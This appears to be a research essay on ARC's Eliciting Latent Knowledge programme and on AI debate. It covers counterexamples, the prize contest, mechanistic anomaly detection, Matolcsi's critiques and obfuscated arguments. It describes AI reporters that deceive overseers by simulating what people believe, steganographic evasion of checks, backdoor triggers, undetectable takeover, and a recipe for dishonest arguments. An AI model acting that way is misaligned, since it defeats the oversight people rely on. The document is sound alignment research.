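ARC then asked whether people could adopt what gradient descent finds. A method called *imitative generalisation* searches for the change to the human Bayes net that lets people make the best predictions. People then use the new net to operate the vault and label the results. This could work if the change only added to what they know, for example by filling in the physics of transistors while leaving the concepts of "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But in the worst case, the best net contains no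 node for a diamond or for anything else familiar. People who use it can predict the footage very well but can't tell whether the diamond is there.

This is an *ontology mismatch*, where an ontology is the set of basic concepts used to describe the world. The usual example is a person who thinks in terms of solid objects and a model that represents the world as atoms. Christiano and colleagues considered such a neat mismatch unlikely. They worried more about messy models whose concepts have no human equivalent at any level. They compared the problem to being given our universe's source code by the aliens who simulate it. We might eventually find the parts that correspond to people and diamonds, and the match might then seem obvious. But they couldn't describe a method for recognising the right match that would work for every neural net, and a search for any match that gives plausible answers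 can turn up the human simulator again.

### Penalties meant to favour honesty

If two reporters give identical answers in training, only something other than their answers can separate them. ARC therefore considered adding a *regulariser*, which is a penalty on how the reporter works. Training then minimises

loss on the questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so training should pick the one with the lower penalty.

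The simplest choice is to penalise complexity, but this can favour the human simulator over the translator if the predictor is complex enough. The translator seems simpler because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world. But the translator can grow with the predictor, and the simulator's size depends only on the human model.

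Christiano and colleagues' most precise example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in a large area, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so patterns with ten times as many cells take about ten times as much space. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, and that description grows more slowly, so with large enough patterns the penalty favours the simulator.

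A penalty on computing time looks more promising, because the simulator has to reason through the human net to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has 10^13 nodes, reusing its work may still mean handling a huge number of them, and reasoning through the human net may be easy by comparison. Asking questions that require infeasible reasoning, such as recovering the message behind a well-encrypted text, gives honesty no advantage because the translator couldn't answer them either. ARC thought this counterexample left more hope than the earlier ones, because it couldn't rule out a clever set of questions that are hard for a simulator and easy for a translator.

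ARC also considered penalizing the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the nodes it reads. This would penalize the human simulator more than the translator, because the simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, or "downstream". Suppose a burglar steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer "stolen" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the screen will rip on camera.

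In the counterexample, a burglar sets up a perfect fake before deciding whether to steal the diamond. Once the fake is in place, it is clear that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It then reports "safe" even when the fake is hiding a theft, which is the case the owner most needs to hear about.

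ARC also considered penalising reporters that would work with many different predictors. A simulator needs only the footage, so it works with almost any predictor, while a translator works with only one. But a simulator could store a description of the right predictor and give nonsense answers with any other. This description would add little to the simulator if the predictor were enormous but easy to describe, like a world of countless atoms that obey a few laws.

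The most elaborate penalty compares answers across many cases. Suppose that a typical plan has a 1% chance of stopping the burglar and a 1% chance of faking the footage, but plans that keep accessing one particular spot in memory have a 49% chance of faking it. The predictor has learned this pattern, which people don't know about. Under these plans the diamond looks safe about half the time. People can't see why, so a human simulator treats successful defence and tampering as equally likely explanations. It reports tampering in 25% of cases, a successful defence in another 25%, and hardly ever both, although two independent events with those chances would coincide about 6% of the time. The penalty might detect the simulator from this odd pattern.

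Christiano and colleagues replied that a bad reporter could look for such patterns and adjust its answers to hide them. This requires information about the direction of people's errors, which it could get from a model only twice the size of the human one. Such a model takes almost no compute compared with a predictor a trillion times as large. They called the general case against consistency checks "very far from watertight", and it does rest on demanding assumptions, since the bad reporter must anticipate the checks and have a suitable middle-sized model available.

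### Proposals from outside

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* responds to ideas that several people sent the center before it opened a contest. One was to install extra cameras that the predictor is never asked about and show their footage to the people writing the labels. A simulator could predict that footage too. Another was to compare hidden tampering with similar action sequences in which the tampering is visible. But an AI could begin by installing a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any small change to the plan would then stop the AI, so nobody would find a similar sequence with visible tampering to compare. The post claims only that such failures are possible, and this one is fairly exotic.

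In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. To win, a proposal had to deal with every counterexample ARC had already published, so that breaking it would take a new counterexample. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers 30 proposals from 25 people. ARC received 197 proposals in all and awarded $274,000, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize for an unfamiliar idea that was especially promising or needed a new idea to break.

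Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. A diamond that never moved and a theft hidden by a perfect fake produce the same footage, so the human simulator gives the same answers in both cases, while the translator's answers differ. But a simulator can also vary its answers by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that a person would find consistent with the footage.

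Others wanted to detect the simulator from the inside, for example by testing whether a second model could use the reporter's calculations to predict what people will say. The trick that defeated reading the payroll code also defeats this test. The second model can't use a scrambled simulator's calculations, and if simulating people takes far less computation than translating, even a scrambled simulator may need less than a translator. ARC had already assumed that simulation could take that little computation. Neither counterexample needed a further assumption, so these proposals earned only honourable mentions.

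The most popular winning idea, from sixteen people or teams, was to train a reporter whose answers help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would be hard to use for such a task. However, a reporter could cheat by *steganography* (hiding one message inside another), encoding information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that people can't check. The Alignment Research Center believed that such channels are almost always available, and it gave no prize to proposals that were vulnerable to them.

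The winning versions restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent with each other. To break them, ARC had to assume that some details of the world, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, can vary without contradicting anything else. ARC called this a substantive extra pessimistic assumption and acknowledged that a reporter might have no practical way to hide information in those details. A designer can leave out questions about the moon, but when tampering is possible, there are always many details that the footage doesn't settle.

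The counterexample to compression also needs an extra assumption. This approach shrinks the predictor's state until it holds enough to answer people's questions but too little to reconstruct the footage the simulator needs. A bad compressor could do the simulating itself, by working out what a person would believe and storing only that. In principle this shrinks the state further than any honest compression, because it discards everything that would mean nothing to people. But the simplest way to do it involves listing every possible world. The counterexample works only if there is a feasible shortcut, and ARC didn't know whether one exists.

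Sam Marks won a prize for requiring the reporter to be continuous. Suppose a series of burglars each put up a fake screen, the first in one second and each later one in half the time of the last, until the tenth screen goes up between two frames of the video. Very little changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the translator's answers barely change, but the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty on sudden switches would catch the simulator if similar situations look similar inside the predictor, but they may not. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence even though it describes a very different world, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too. This counterexample also relies on an assumption about the predictor, though not a very strange one.

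The remaining families that ARC discussed with the prizes met more specialised counterexamples.

| Proposal | How it could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Penalise a reporter for reading many of the predictor's internal values | Fewer values may be enough to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true |
| Alter the predictor's state until the reporter changes one answer, rerun the predictor and check that the other answers make sense | The reporter detects the alteration and simulates a person answering about an imaginary case |
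| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors, changing each one as little as possible | A predictor adopts a completely new way of predicting, and simulating people is the smaller change |
| Let the predictor pass some of its work to a model of human reasoning | It describes a fictional scene that gets the model to run some unrelated calculation |

Another idea was to train the reporter on the judgments of more and more careful evaluators and hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. But it might extrapolate only to a slightly better evaluator, whom some tampering still fools. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, conditioning the model on the quality of its oversight to try to draw out what it knows about an ideal evaluator.

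### What the failures have in common

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says all its counterexamples rest on a mismatch between the predictor's ontology and people's. Before the contest, ARC listed nine features of an imagined world, and a new proposal had to work in a world with all nine. In that world, for example, the human net is far simpler than the predictor's and easy to reason through. Each human concept depends on a large share of the predictor's nodes, but the predictor still has a short description. It can also sometimes predict what people will believe before it can predict what is true.

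In such a world, translation takes much more computation than simulation. As the predictor grows, a penalty on size or time stays about the same for the simulator but rises for the translator, so it eventually favours the simulator, which is the wrong reporter. ARC also had a general way to attack cleverer penalties, which was to imagine a reporter that works out what behaviour the training rewards and produces it.

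The case against better labels is stronger than the case against penalties. A simulator of sufficiently well-informed people gives the same answers as an honest reporter on everything those people can label, and this hardly depends on the details of the predictor. The case against penalties depends on more of the nine features, several of which are on the list because some proposal would have worked without them. Each feature is plausible alone, but nobody has shown that they can all hold at once, because ARC left it to entrants to show that they couldn't. This fits ARC's worst-case standard.

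Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a training method cannot guarantee honesty, even with perfect feedback, if it looks only at behaviour and does not favour one system over another that performs equally well in training. In their example, an AI learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of them right. An AI that reports whether the code is correct and one that reports what the engineer would say both score perfectly in training, but they differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer. The training method may produce either one. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable system ends up simulating the evaluator.

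The proof is short because it relies mainly on the assumption that the training method is "indifferent". Real training methods have biases, and the theorem doesn't establish how often they would find the honest system. But it doesn't depend on an ontology mismatch, since Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables. Sharing all their concepts would therefore not be enough to make a method that relies on behaviour alone work. The theorem doesn't apply to a method that penalises the reporter's internal workings, because such a method isn't indifferent.

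Nobody has proved a similar result for penalties, and Christiano and colleagues didn't think they had an informal argument for one. Several of their penalties seemed able to handle the simplest version of the human simulator, and the researchers were no longer sure a fundamental difficulty lay behind the many technical ones. Their report ends with a few approaches that have no clear counterexample, partly because nobody had made them precise enough to test against one. One approach would use a penalty strong enough that even a bad reporter has to translate as one step in its work, and then try to separate that step from the shortcuts around it.

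Later designs have made modest claims. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system that must state its reasoning about hidden facts in ordinary language and is penalized when its probabilities contradict one another. The paper presents this as a partial remedy, for knowledge that the system can put into words. But an ontology mismatch is a problem precisely because some of the predictor's knowledge may be hard to put into words.

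This record shows at most that no known loss function reliably prefers an honest reporter in the worst case. It doesn't prove that none could, although the theorem comes close to proving this for losses that depend only on the reporter's answers. For losses that also depend on how the reporter reaches its answers, the only evidence is a list of failed attempts, and some of the counterexamples may describe reporters that could never exist.

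## How did ARC and its critics read the failure to solve ELK?

In December 2021, before ARC opened the ELK prize contest, Christiano and colleagues expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. They differed on the odds, with Christiano giving about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change ARC's picture of the problem. They expected the problem to look very different by the time they got stuck, if they ever did.

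ARC had hoped for a solution on paper or a test case that defeated every strategy, but by the end of 2022 it had neither. It is harder to tell whether the 25% forecast of "major progress" came true, because ARC hadn't said in advance what would qualify. It changed its approach almost completely that year, which someone could count as a new picture of the problem. If "major progress" had meant a solution, the 25% forecast and Christiano's 50% estimate that a solution exists would together imply a 50% chance of finding one in the first year if it exists. A year without one should then have lowered his estimate to 33%. He meant something looser, so the year should have lowered it less.

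### From honest answers to normal reasons

The new approach came from a short list of ideas in the 2021 report, and a year later ARC was working almost entirely on it. The idea was that a human simulator and a direct translator may both give consistent answers, but for different reasons, and that a training method might be able to tell those reasons apart. Christiano and colleagues had warned that the approach would probably run into philosophical problems that alignment researchers had worked on for years.

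The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) explains the plan with the same diamond and vault. ARC starts from a set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault, then looks for a *mechanistic explanation* of why the predictor forecasts a diamond there, based only on the predictor's weights and inputs. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the picture hardly changes from one frame to the next. If a burglar swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the predicted footage looks the same, but the arrangement of atoms was not stable, so the usual explanation doesn't cover this case. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* means flagging cases like this one, where a good result arises for an unusual reason.

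ARC expects to write the explanation in a formal language and have an algorithm check whether it applies, so no person has to understand it. The plan avoids the ontology mismatch because it never translates the predictor's concepts into human ones. Instead, it treats "the diamond is safe" as whatever normally makes the diamond appear on camera. The plan also no longer relies on training a reporter to match people's answers, which gave the human simulator its advantage.

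A prediction can have many causes, so ARC proposed a cautious rule. Suppose that in the training cases the diamond appears safe because nobody tried to steal it (60%), a locked door stopped a burglar (39.8%), a guard dog stopped one (0.1%) or someone tampered with the camera (0.1%). ARC doesn't know which of these reasons are bad, but it prepared the cases carefully enough to be confident that bad ones account for at most 0.5% of them. So it considers every set of reasons that together explain at least 99.5% of the cases, and a new case passes only if all of these sets can explain it. A locked door passes because no set can reach 99.5% without it. Tampering fails because some sets leave it out. The guard dog fails for the same reason, even though the diamond really is safe in that case.

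ARC thought it could manage false alarms like the guard dog. It was more worried about an AI that does something new and good, because if nobody tried to rob the vault in training, the AI's first clever defence is as unusual as tampering. ARC suggested comparing two sensors, such as the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When the AI stops a burglar, their readings match because the diamond is there, but a burglar who fakes both readings makes them match for a reason unrelated to the diamond. An algorithm that traced both readings back to their shared cause might therefore distinguish a defence from a fake. ARC put this idea aside until it knew what its explanations would look like.

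### What the new plan assumes

The new plan doesn't need a loss function that favours the direct translator, but it requires every surprising behaviour of a neural network to have an explanation that ARC can find with reasonable effort.

The first half of this assumption is known as the *no-coincidence principle*, a name that *Returning to ARC* credits to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. ARC researcher Mike Winer illustrates it with circuits that shuffle the 2^N strings of N bits. A random circuit of this kind should act much like a random shuffle, so the chance that it leaves every string in place is about 1 in (2^N)!, which is practically zero. If a circuit does this anyway, the principle implies that something in its structure explains why. For example, its second half may undo its first half.

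The main support for the principle is that mathematicians and physicists have nearly always been able to explain the patterns they found. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has pointed to a possible exception. The Hadamard conjecture states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The great majority of mathematicians believed it, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple reason why it should be true and couldn't find one.

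The second half of the assumption is riskier. ARC acknowledged in 2022 that finding explanations seemed quite difficult and that there was a good chance nobody could do it. It went ahead partly because, in the examples where its search methods failed, gradient descent seemed unable to learn an honest reporter even from correct labels, so perhaps no approach to ELK would work there. These examples are the closest ARC came to the test case it had hoped for in 2021, though it called them only good candidates.

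The plan also needs an efficient way to tell which mechanism produced a given prediction. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* treats this as a separate problem from finding the explanation. ARC had therefore replaced one doubtful assumption with several. This could be an improvement if the new assumptions are more likely to be true or easier to test, but the plan overcomes the human simulator counterexample only if all of them hold.

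### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC made the claim about explanations much more precise. If a model does something terrible only very rarely, it is impractical to measure how often by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Estimating the risk by running the model would take about 10^18 samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the results.

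The *matching sampling principle* states that an estimator with a good explanation of a network can always do at least as well as sampling. Let M be the network, θ its parameters, x a random input and c a random context, which works like a question about the network. The estimator G receives θ, c and an explanation π that is at most about as long as θ. For any tolerance ε, it may take about as long as running the network 1/ε² times, and its error must satisfy

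E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]].

The right-hand side is the average squared error from running the network on 1/ε² random inputs and taking the mean. The context c prevents π from just containing the answer for G to copy.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC can't yet define formally. Roughly, its estimates may never rely on the assumption that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. Without an explanation for those outputs, a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n, because the tests change its estimate only for those 100 inputs. This seems absurdly cautious for most purposes, but it makes sense for a model that may behave well only when tested.

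A stronger version of the principle also limits the time needed to find the explanation. Every training procedure must have a corresponding explaining procedure that monitors the training and produces π in about the same time. A developer would then need roughly twice the usual resources for training, which the Alignment Research Center considers a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe.

During 2025 ARC found an estimator that is competitive with sampling for the overlap of randomly chosen half-spaces (regions on one side of a flat boundary). It also had one for networks with random weights, supported by experiments and a sketch of a proof. Neither case has any learned structure to explain, so the explanation π is empty in both. The results therefore show that mechanistic estimates can be accurate, but they hardly test whether anyone can find explanations. The closest to a real test was a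 two-layer network in which only the second layer learns, where ARC reported substantial progress but no solution.

### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because its plan no longer seemed viable. In three posts that year, Matolcsi estimated about a 0% chance that the full plan would work and reported that ARC's researchers usually estimated 10–20%.

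Matolcsi was most worried by the objection that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually occurred together in its training data. The full explanation involves an American election, which nobody can find in the weights. ARC has to accept such *empirical regularities* as brute facts. But if it also accepts "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it has learned nothing about whether the model is only pretending. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities ARC should accept.

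A related problem is how to allocate limited computing power. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An algorithm rewarded for good explanations might then rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never used. There are countless facts like this, and the algorithm could use up its computing power on them before it reached the part of the model that plans to deceive people. Matolcsi called this problem *capacity allocation* and thought ARC had no solution to it.

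Even with good explanations, anomaly detection may raise too many false alarms. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots. The AI shoots them down with a swarm of its own, and the diamond drops back into place. If no training case involved robots, it is hard to see why an algorithm would flag tampering but let this defence pass. Matolcsi's former colleagues expected false alarms only in outlandish cases, but Matolcsi feared that a new type of drill might trigger one.

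ARC's answer was that partial tampering tends to make the cameras disagree. Removing half of an AI's honest actions may let the burglar take the diamond, but all the cameras will still agree. Removing half of its tampering may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty room. An algorithm could therefore remove parts of a plan and check whether the predicted pictures still match. But suppose the burglar is tampering with the cameras and the AI is defending them. Removing half of the AI's defence then makes the cameras disagree, so the algorithm flags an honest plan. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no fix for it.

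An algorithm that looks for unusual reasons behind an AI's actions might also miss real betrayals. An AI that behaves well in training to gain people's trust, and later turns on them, may do both for the same reason, which is to gain power.

ARC's other plan was to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and train the model to reduce it. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi considers an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of one particular huge number. Random inputs would almost never contain those factors, just as they would almost never contain the 40-digit reference number that the payroll program waited for, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too close to zero to affect training. One could instead try to find out how likely the AI thinks it is to see the factors, but that requires getting a model to reveal what it believes, which is the ELK problem.

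These objections differ in strength. A few are counterexamples in ARC's own sense, such as the AI that defends its cameras. But Matolcsi wrote that most of them were that the plan was extremely ambitious and ARC had almost nothing to build it from. That is a good reason to expect ARC to fail soon, but a much weaker reason to think that no explanations exist.

### The replies

One ARC researcher replied in 2025 that the strongest argument for the research didn't depend on the full plan. The researcher argued that a formal theory of explanation that worked convincingly on neural networks would very likely be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this smaller goal required a way to handle empirical regularities. After thinking it over and discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that any realistic use of the theory for alignment would have to deal with them.

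Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now had much clearer answers. When Matolcsi was there, ARC expected to accept some purely logical facts without explanation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano agreed that this was worrying, because ARC might then also accept "the model tells the truth" without explanation. ARC now intends to explain everything that happens inside a computation and to accept unexplained facts only about data from outside it. For a chess network, ARC should be able to work out how much losing the queen lowers the chance of winning, more accurately than by playing many games.

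Christiano also thought that ARC no longer needed to draw Matolcsi's line, because it could prefer simpler facts. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact that takes up a tiny part of the network. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that looks for the simplest facts would have to break it down further.

On capacity allocation, ARC no longer tries to choose which behaviours to explain. It wants a single explanation, about as large as the network, that captures all the structure the network learned. The explanation leaves out details without structure, which the estimator handles by computing for longer. ARC still faces a similar choice about which facts to learn from the data, and it proposes learning roughly those the model learned.

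These replies deal with the objections as Matolcsi stated them, but they are still plans. Christiano expected to be able to test the treatment of outside data fairly quickly once ARC could explain networks in purely computational settings, but ARC can't do that yet. He also conceded that the changes made the whole plan look much more ambitious, because they moved the difficulty to the plan's earlier steps. His replies didn't address the tiny robots or the AI that always acts for its usual reason.

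### ARC's position in 2026

Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do the same for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. His 50% estimate from 2021 was for a different question, whether a solution to worst-case ELK is possible at all. He still thinks ARC's plan is worth pursuing because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he considers the plan the best single backup.

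Christiano also sees a significant probability that, if ARC is going to fail, it will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. In the comments he adds that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks. It has a collection of these called AlgZoo, including one with only 432 parameters that finds the second-largest number in a list. Explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone, and he is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

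Anomaly detection has become a minor part of ARC's plan. Winer lists it as an optional ingredient and writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Winer can't describe how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC could. *MAD Agenda*, an attempt from outside ARC, proposes some concrete conjectures whose proof or refutation would be progress on the problem. The "huge red flag" that Winer warned of concerns an earlier step, turning structure into advice, so it would threaten the whole plan with or without anomaly detection.

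Nothing published since August settles the matter. The Alignment Research Center has extended its estimators to a broader class of random problems and opened a public challenge. In September, Christiano cited the "continued difficulty of alignment" as one reason to fear a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). In November, he told an interviewer that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He hopes AI systems will work out a solution themselves as they rapidly improve.

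### A narrower claim or a postponed difficulty?

ARC's supporters can fairly say that this record shows ARC honestly narrowing the problem. In 2021 nobody could say what result would show that ELK was impossible. ARC now has a claim with an error bound and a time limit, a set of tiny networks to try it on, and a date by which it expects to know more. Christiano's remark about moving the difficulty to the earlier steps also counts in ARC's favour, since a group that wanted to protect its plan would more likely leave the hardest part until last.

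But this is true only of the work on explanations. The original question was how to tell a real diamond from a perfect fake. Answering it was the purpose of the 2022 plan but is now optional, and Christiano does not mention it in any of his three ambitious goals.

One of Christiano's examples, from the comments on *Returning to ARC*, shows the gap. Suppose ARC has an excellent estimator and uses it to estimate how likely an investigation is to find that something has gone horribly wrong. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, but it won't if the model can take over in a way that no investigation would detect. This is the same problem as the thief hidden by a perfect fake picture. To catch that thief, ARC would have to define the diamond as the cause of what people normally observe. Christiano has some ideas about why this should work but calls them "far from a complete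 story."

The critics' reading therefore seems right about ELK itself, even if Christiano has good answers to several of Matolcsi's points. If ARC can't explain its tiny networks by August 2027, that will be evidence against its way of finding explanations. It will be evidence against ELK only to the extent that every solution needs such explanations. Even if ARC does explain the networks, it will still have to show how to use an explanation to tell a diamond from a convincing fake.

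## Why can a false argument survive a debate?

In ELK, the person asking the questions has no independent way to check the model's answers. Debate adds a second AI system that gains by exposing false answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and training rewards the winner. After enough debates, the model should give honest answers even without a debate.

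"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full answer would compare every destination in every respect, but the debate follows a single line of objections until neither side can change the judge's mind. If both debaters are strong, that line is evidence about the arguments they left out, because a debater with a better objection would have used it.

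When Bob can't find a flaw in Alice's argument, the judge treats this as a sign that the argument is sound. That makes sense only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Debate's core assumption is that finding a flaw in a false argument is easier than making the argument, or at least not much harder.

### A weak judge and two unlimited debaters

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can help a weak judge. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, but suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test a million. Alice must also give a count for each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number.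 The judge tests that number and Alice loses. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no wrong count to attack.

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. "Reasonable" here means polynomial, so the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. For any yes-or-no problem in PSPACE, there is a judge who needs only polynomial time and who reaches the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. The answer to a question q is yes exactly when

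∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where H is the judge's decision, x₀ is Alice's first statement and x₁ is Bob's reply. In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge decides for her. A judge working alone can settle only problems in P, which are those a computer can solve in polynomial time. PSPACE is believed to be far larger, and includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

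The proof assumes perfect play, which means that debaters always find the best possible reply, however much computing that takes. In the prime example, Bob has to know the true count for each half. This is easy up to a million, but nobody can count all the primes with up to 300 digits, so Bob might not know which half to attack. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and didn't expect practical systems to handle all of PSPACE. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) called the assumption of unlimited computing power too strong.

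In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues consider a counting debate in which both debaters know the correct total for a huge range, but can count exactly only over short stretches of it and must estimate the rest. Alice adds 8 to the true total and spreads the excess evenly, so each of her counts looks like a reasonable estimate. At each step, Bob has to guess which half of the remaining range to attack, and he leaves behind about half of the remaining errors. If it takes ten guesses to reach a stretch short enough to count, the chance that this stretch contains an error is about 8 in 1,024, or less than 1%.

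### Failures that a new rule repaired

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI began testing debate with human debaters and judges. Debaters who had studied a physics problem stood in for a capable AI system, and judges who knew little physics stood in for its human overseers. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed careful thought but little mathematics. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early debates in free text didn't work reliably, even with smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

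One reason false arguments survived was that dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. The researchers therefore divided debates into rounds. Each side makes a few claims, the other side objects to some of them, and one disputed claim becomes the topic of the next round. The last round should be about something very narrow, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

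A debater can also mislead with claims that are all true. Someone might argue that Bali is the cheapest holiday because its hotels and restaurants cost less, without mentioning the flights. The honest debater then has no false claim to pick for the next round. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding to every round the question of which answer is better, given the claims made so far. The honest debater can choose that question as the next topic and bring up the flights.

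Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In a question about an iceberg in a tub with an air bubble inside the ice, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, displaces more water, and makes the tub overflow. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but they don't displace more. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

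The repair was *cross-examination*. The system saves a copy of each debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which step is under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that best avoids the attack. If its answers vary, the opponent can show this to the judge. With human debaters, a teammate who has read only the earlier part of the debate can play the role of the copy.

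Requiring debaters to give up part of their score to choose the next topic stopped them from repeating the same question forever. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes explained that honest debaters who know where the mistake is regain these points when they expose it, while dishonest ones keep losing points and never find a mistake.

Barnes and Christiano also had to change the scoring rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. If the judge rewards the debater whose estimate turns out closer to the truth, the exaggeration beats an honest estimate 98% of the time. Under the new rule, debaters get the best expected score by stating their real probabilities.

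In most of these cases, the honest debater knew what was wrong with the opponent's argument, but the old rules made it hard to show the judge. A better rule can make that easier, but it can't help much if neither debater knows where the flaw is.

### An argument that neither side can refute

Barnes ran into this difficulty while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Without friction, both jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, seemed to show that one jet would go farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the bad step. The perpetual motion argument might still have persuaded a judge, but Barnes and colleagues noted that the judge would then be weighing two large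 arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had a general recipe for making such arguments:

1. Start with the false answer and pick a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
2. Make sure that an honest debater might plausibly say it, and that it would help support the answer if the judge accepted it.
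3. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend each of these two statements in the same way, with new sub-claims.

A version in formal logic shows why this works. Let F be the false answer, and let A be a sub-claim that both debaters consider equally likely to be true or false. The dishonest debater asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, "if A, then F" is false because F is false, and otherwise "A" is the false one. An honest debater who knows that F is false therefore knows that one of the assertions is false, but can't tell which without finding out whether A is true.

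To defend "A", the dishonest debater picks another claim, B, that is 50% likely to be true, and asserts "if B, then A" and "if 'B implies A' is true, then A is true". Splitting "if A, then F" in the same way brings the total to four statements. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements, and still only one is false.

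The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. This doesn't help much, because no single step is a deliberate lie. The honest debater can say only that each step is about 99.9% likely to be true and that one of them must be false.

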